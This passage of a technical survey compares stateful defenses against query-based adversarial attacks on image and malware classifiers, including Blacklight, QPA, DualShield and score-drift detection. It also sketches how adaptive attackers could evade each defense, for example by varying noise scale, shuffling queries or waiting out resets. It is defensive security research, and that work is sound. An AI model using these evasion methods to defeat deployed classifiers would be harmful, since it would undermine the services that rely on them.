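The defender can also keep one grid and look up the codes that a window might have had before the noise. At β = 2.55 and w = 20, noise leaves 44% of windows unchanged, changes one code in another 37%, and changes two codes in 15%. A noisy value almost always crosses the edge nearest to it. Replacing one code at a time with the code across its value's nearest edge takes 20 extra lookups per window and recovers all the windows with one change, raising the share matched to 81%. Also replacing every pair of codes takes 211 lookups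 in total and raises the share to 95%.

Checking the bins across the closest edges first, as in the multi-probe search of Lv and colleagues, should take fewer lookups. About 98% of crossings come from values within 2β of an edge. At this noise level, a window of 20 typically contains four such values, and trying every combination of them takes 16 lookups. A window of 50 typically contains ten, which takes about 1,000 lookups. In a flat window, all the values may be close to an edge, so the number of combinations can exceed a million.

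Blacklight would need another change to use this method, because it picks the windows for a fingerprint by their hashes. A changed code can therefore remove a window from the selection before the defender looks up its neighbours. Choosing windows by secret positions would avoid this.

Probing near the edges works against random noise but not against the sparse changes of Lee and colleagues. A value that moves by exactly q lands in the next bin at the same distance from the edge as before, so it is usually not close to an edge. The defender could check both neighbouring bins for each of the 20 values, which takes 41 lookups per window, but the attacker could then change two values in each block or move one value by two bin widths.

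### Hashes that resist deliberate changes

A related problem in content matching is that people slightly alter banned or copyrighted pictures and upload them again. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes DualShield for services that already use a neural network as a perceptual hash. The service adds normally distributed random noise to both the stored picture and the new one, compares their hashes, repeats this many times, and takes the majority decision.

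Averaging over noise makes the decision change gradually as the picture changes, which allows a proof. Let σ be the scale of the service's own noise, and let p_A be a statistical lower limit on the share of noisy comparisons that give a match. If p_A is above one half, no change to the new picture with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can turn the match into a non-match. For example, R equals σ when 84% of the comparisons agree. The function Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution lies.

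DualShield reached a guaranteed radius of about 0.3 for all eight hashes tested. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to noise of 1.4 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.2 levels on a 224 by 224 pixel picture. The measured protection was much stronger than the guarantee. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash and the defense succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, down from 98.6%, while attackers without this knowledge succeeded 1.3% of the time, down from 20.6%.

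Part of this protection comes from altering the original picture imperceptibly before publication to move it away from the matching threshold, so that the attacker has only the altered version to start from. A classifier service cannot do this, because in a query-based attack the attacker supplies both the first picture and the later ones. The service could still use the voting, but that requires many hash computations for each comparison and gives up the fast table lookup.

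Voting also does not work with exact matching of windows. If Blacklight's operator added noise of 2.55 levels to two identical CIFAR-10 pictures, the pictures would share only about 15 of 50 hashes, so most votes would be against a match.

### Measuring the distance instead

A defense that compares real numbers has no bin edges. Noise of scale β on d pixel values has a length close to β√d, so a distance threshold τ catches nearly every copy with β below τ/√d and almost none with β above it, wherever the pixel values lie. The defense therefore always catches the smallest perturbations, which can avoid an exact match.

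Li and colleagues found that, on varied pictures, consecutive attack queries were at least 20 times closer together than benign pairs, so the threshold can be fairly high. If the values of unrelated pictures differ by 85 levels on average (as a root mean square), a threshold at a tenth of that distance catches noise of up to 8.5 levels, and one at a quarter catches noise of up to 21. If benign users submit near-copies, such as camera stills, the defender would have to set the threshold much lower. The attacker can still find the threshold from the rejections and use slightly more noise, but the higher the threshold, the more that noise hinders the attack.

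The learned embeddings used by Chen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also have no bin edges, but they have a weakness that pixel distance lacks. A small change to the picture may move its embedding a long way if the attacker can find the right direction.

The main objection to measuring distances was that searching a large store takes too long. A defense can avoid much of this search by using hash tables to find the stored pictures that share at least one hash with the query, then measuring the distance only to those. With w = 50 and noise of 2.55 levels, Blacklight almost never flags a copy. But if the windows change independently, the chance that at least one of the copy's hashes matches is about 99.9%, and the distance check would then recognise the copy.

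Such a design would still miss copies that share no hashes. At 13 levels of noise, about 40% of CIFAR-10 copies would share at least one hash, and almost no ImageNet copies would. The operator would also have to store the pictures or reduced versions of them. A million pictures of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 150 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for their fingerprints. Customers may also not want the service to keep their images.

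### Adding up weak resemblances

All these repairs still assess a query by its closest match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead adds up similarities over the whole attack. Its method, QPA, builds a graph with one point for each query and links each new query to the most similar earlier one. The link's strength is the share of hash values the two have in common. For colour images, QPA uses PIHA's hashes.

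The operator starts the graph with about 1,000 benign pictures. QPA links a new query to an image already in the graph only if their similarity exceeds the 90th percentile of the similarities among these pictures. It then adds up the link strengths in each connected group of queries and uses Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, to find groups with unusually high sums. (The paper prints the decision rule with the inequality reversed; an outlier has a test value above the critical value.) A small neural network then analyzes the shape of each suspicious group, because an attack tends to form clusters around successive starting images, while benign groups are irregular.

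Summing similarities across queries can expose an attack even when each query stays below the threshold. A copy that shares 6 of 50 hashes has a similarity of 0.12, which is too low for a threshold of 0.5 to catch. A hundred such copies add up to 12, and the sum keeps growing as the attack continues. In one attack on an ImageNet picture, 97.4% of the queries evaded Blacklight, and the attack succeeded after 3,075 queries. QPA stopped the same kind of attack after 614 queries, although every individual similarity was below the usual threshold.

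Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA against the adapted attacks of Feng and colleagues, and the attacker could see QPA's decisions throughout. The attacks succeeded about 4% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The success rate of the adapted noise attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The comparison figures for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face collection are identical to those of Feng and colleagues in all 36 cases, so they were probably copied and are not a second confirmation that Blacklight and PIHA fail.

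QPA also produced far fewer false alarms on video, flagging 0.23% of frames from 100 videos of faces, while Blacklight flagged 32% and PIHA 24%. Blacklight's developers had reported only 1.74% for frames of celebrity videos, and the two tests may have sampled the frames differently. QPA needs its neural network as well as the sum, because without the network its false positive rate on ordinary pictures rose to 5.3% on average.

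The method examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and it first detected an attack after about 20 on average. Square Attack and QEBA sometimes finish within ten queries, so they had the highest success rates, at 20% and 18% respectively, both on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can also stop before being detected and continue after the store's daily reset. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that such an attack would take 333 days, dividing the average of 6,721 queries per attack by the 20 that QPA needs to detect an attack. That average includes very slow attacks. SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defense, and QPA took 45 queries to detect it, so an attacker using SurFree could finish in about four days.

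Feng and colleagues designed their adaptation method for defenses that check one query at a time. Once QPA has flagged a group, the attacker cannot tell whether the latest query was too similar or just belonged to that group. An attacker who knew about the graph might try to prevent links from forming by using enough noise, starting with the first query, to lower similarities to the level of benign queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks with such large steps mostly fail, which is plausible for the label-only attacks but less certain for attacks that use scores.

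### Looking for progress in the classifier's scores

Lee and colleagues use the order of the queries differently. Once their detector finds a group of at least 15 similar queries, it tracks the classifier's score across the group for the category assigned to the first query. This score tends to drift during an attack. The operator can see the scores even if the service returns only labels.

To detect the drift, they use the Ljung–Box test. Let r_k be the correlation between scores that are k places apart in a sequence of n queries. The test adds up the squared correlations for the first h distances:

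$$n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

If the scores are independent, a value this high should be rare, and the detector flags the group when the probability of such a value is below 2.5%. At this threshold, the detector caught every 15-query sequence from Square Attack and wrongly flagged 2% of benign sequences.

Lee and colleagues then prepared 100 attack sequences of 50 queries each and 300 benign ones, including successive camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the full detector flagged all the attack sequences and none of the benign ones. Default Blacklight also flagged every attack, but flagged 197 of the benign sequences on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet.

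Their other main result is harder to interpret. In a test with a mixed stream of queries, the detector had an average true positive rate of 100%, with an average false positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. For this test, they define the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that do not belong to an attack, and the true positive rate as the share that do. The two rates should therefore add up to 100%, but they report 100% and 28% for Blacklight against the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10.

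The difference is large. The stream contained 7,000 benign queries, so a rate of 6% among benign queries would mean 420 false alarms. If the stream also contained all 20 attack excerpts of 50 queries, a false share of 6% among the flagged queries would mean about 64. The same doubt applies to the 31% and 42% reported for Blacklight. The false share among flagged queries also depends on how common attacks are. If a service has few attackers, nearly all flags could be false even if the detector rarely makes a mistake.

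Lee and colleagues ran the adapted attacks only against the similarity test, not the score test. An attacker who knows about the score test could try to remove the correlation. The noisy copies used for one gradient estimate do not depend on each other's answers, so the attacker can submit them in random order or mix in queries from several attacks. Benign scores may also drift. A person walking slowly through a camera's view could produce a smooth rise and fall, although the camera stills in the experiment did not cause this problem.

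In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) try to use the pattern of changes between queries to detect that someone is constructing an adversarial example. They attribute the distinctive patterns to concentration of measure, the tendency of random quantities to become almost constant in high dimensions. For example, the distance between two independent noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture is close to √2 β√d, with a spread of only about 1.3%, while distances between ordinary pictures vary much more.

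This regularity does not depend on the noise scale β, so an attacker cannot hide it by adding more noise. But drawing a different β for each query would make the distances vary. The attacker could still use the answers by weighting each one to account for its query's β, though the gradient estimate would be less efficient.

For some kinds of input, closeness between queries is a poor sign of an attack. A malware classifier often receives a list of features that are either present or absent. An attacker cannot add a little noise to such a list, so they insert features taken from harmless programs instead. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) found that earlier stateful defenses did much worse on this kind of data. Their defense computes several scores from the recent queries, including the distances between them, the features they share and how unusual they are, as measured by a neural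 network trained to reconstruct normal inputs. A second model learns how to weigh these scores. Rashid and Such report that the defense reduced successful evasion by more than 80% for Android and Windows malware, and that even an attacker with complete knowledge of it achieved no significant evasion.
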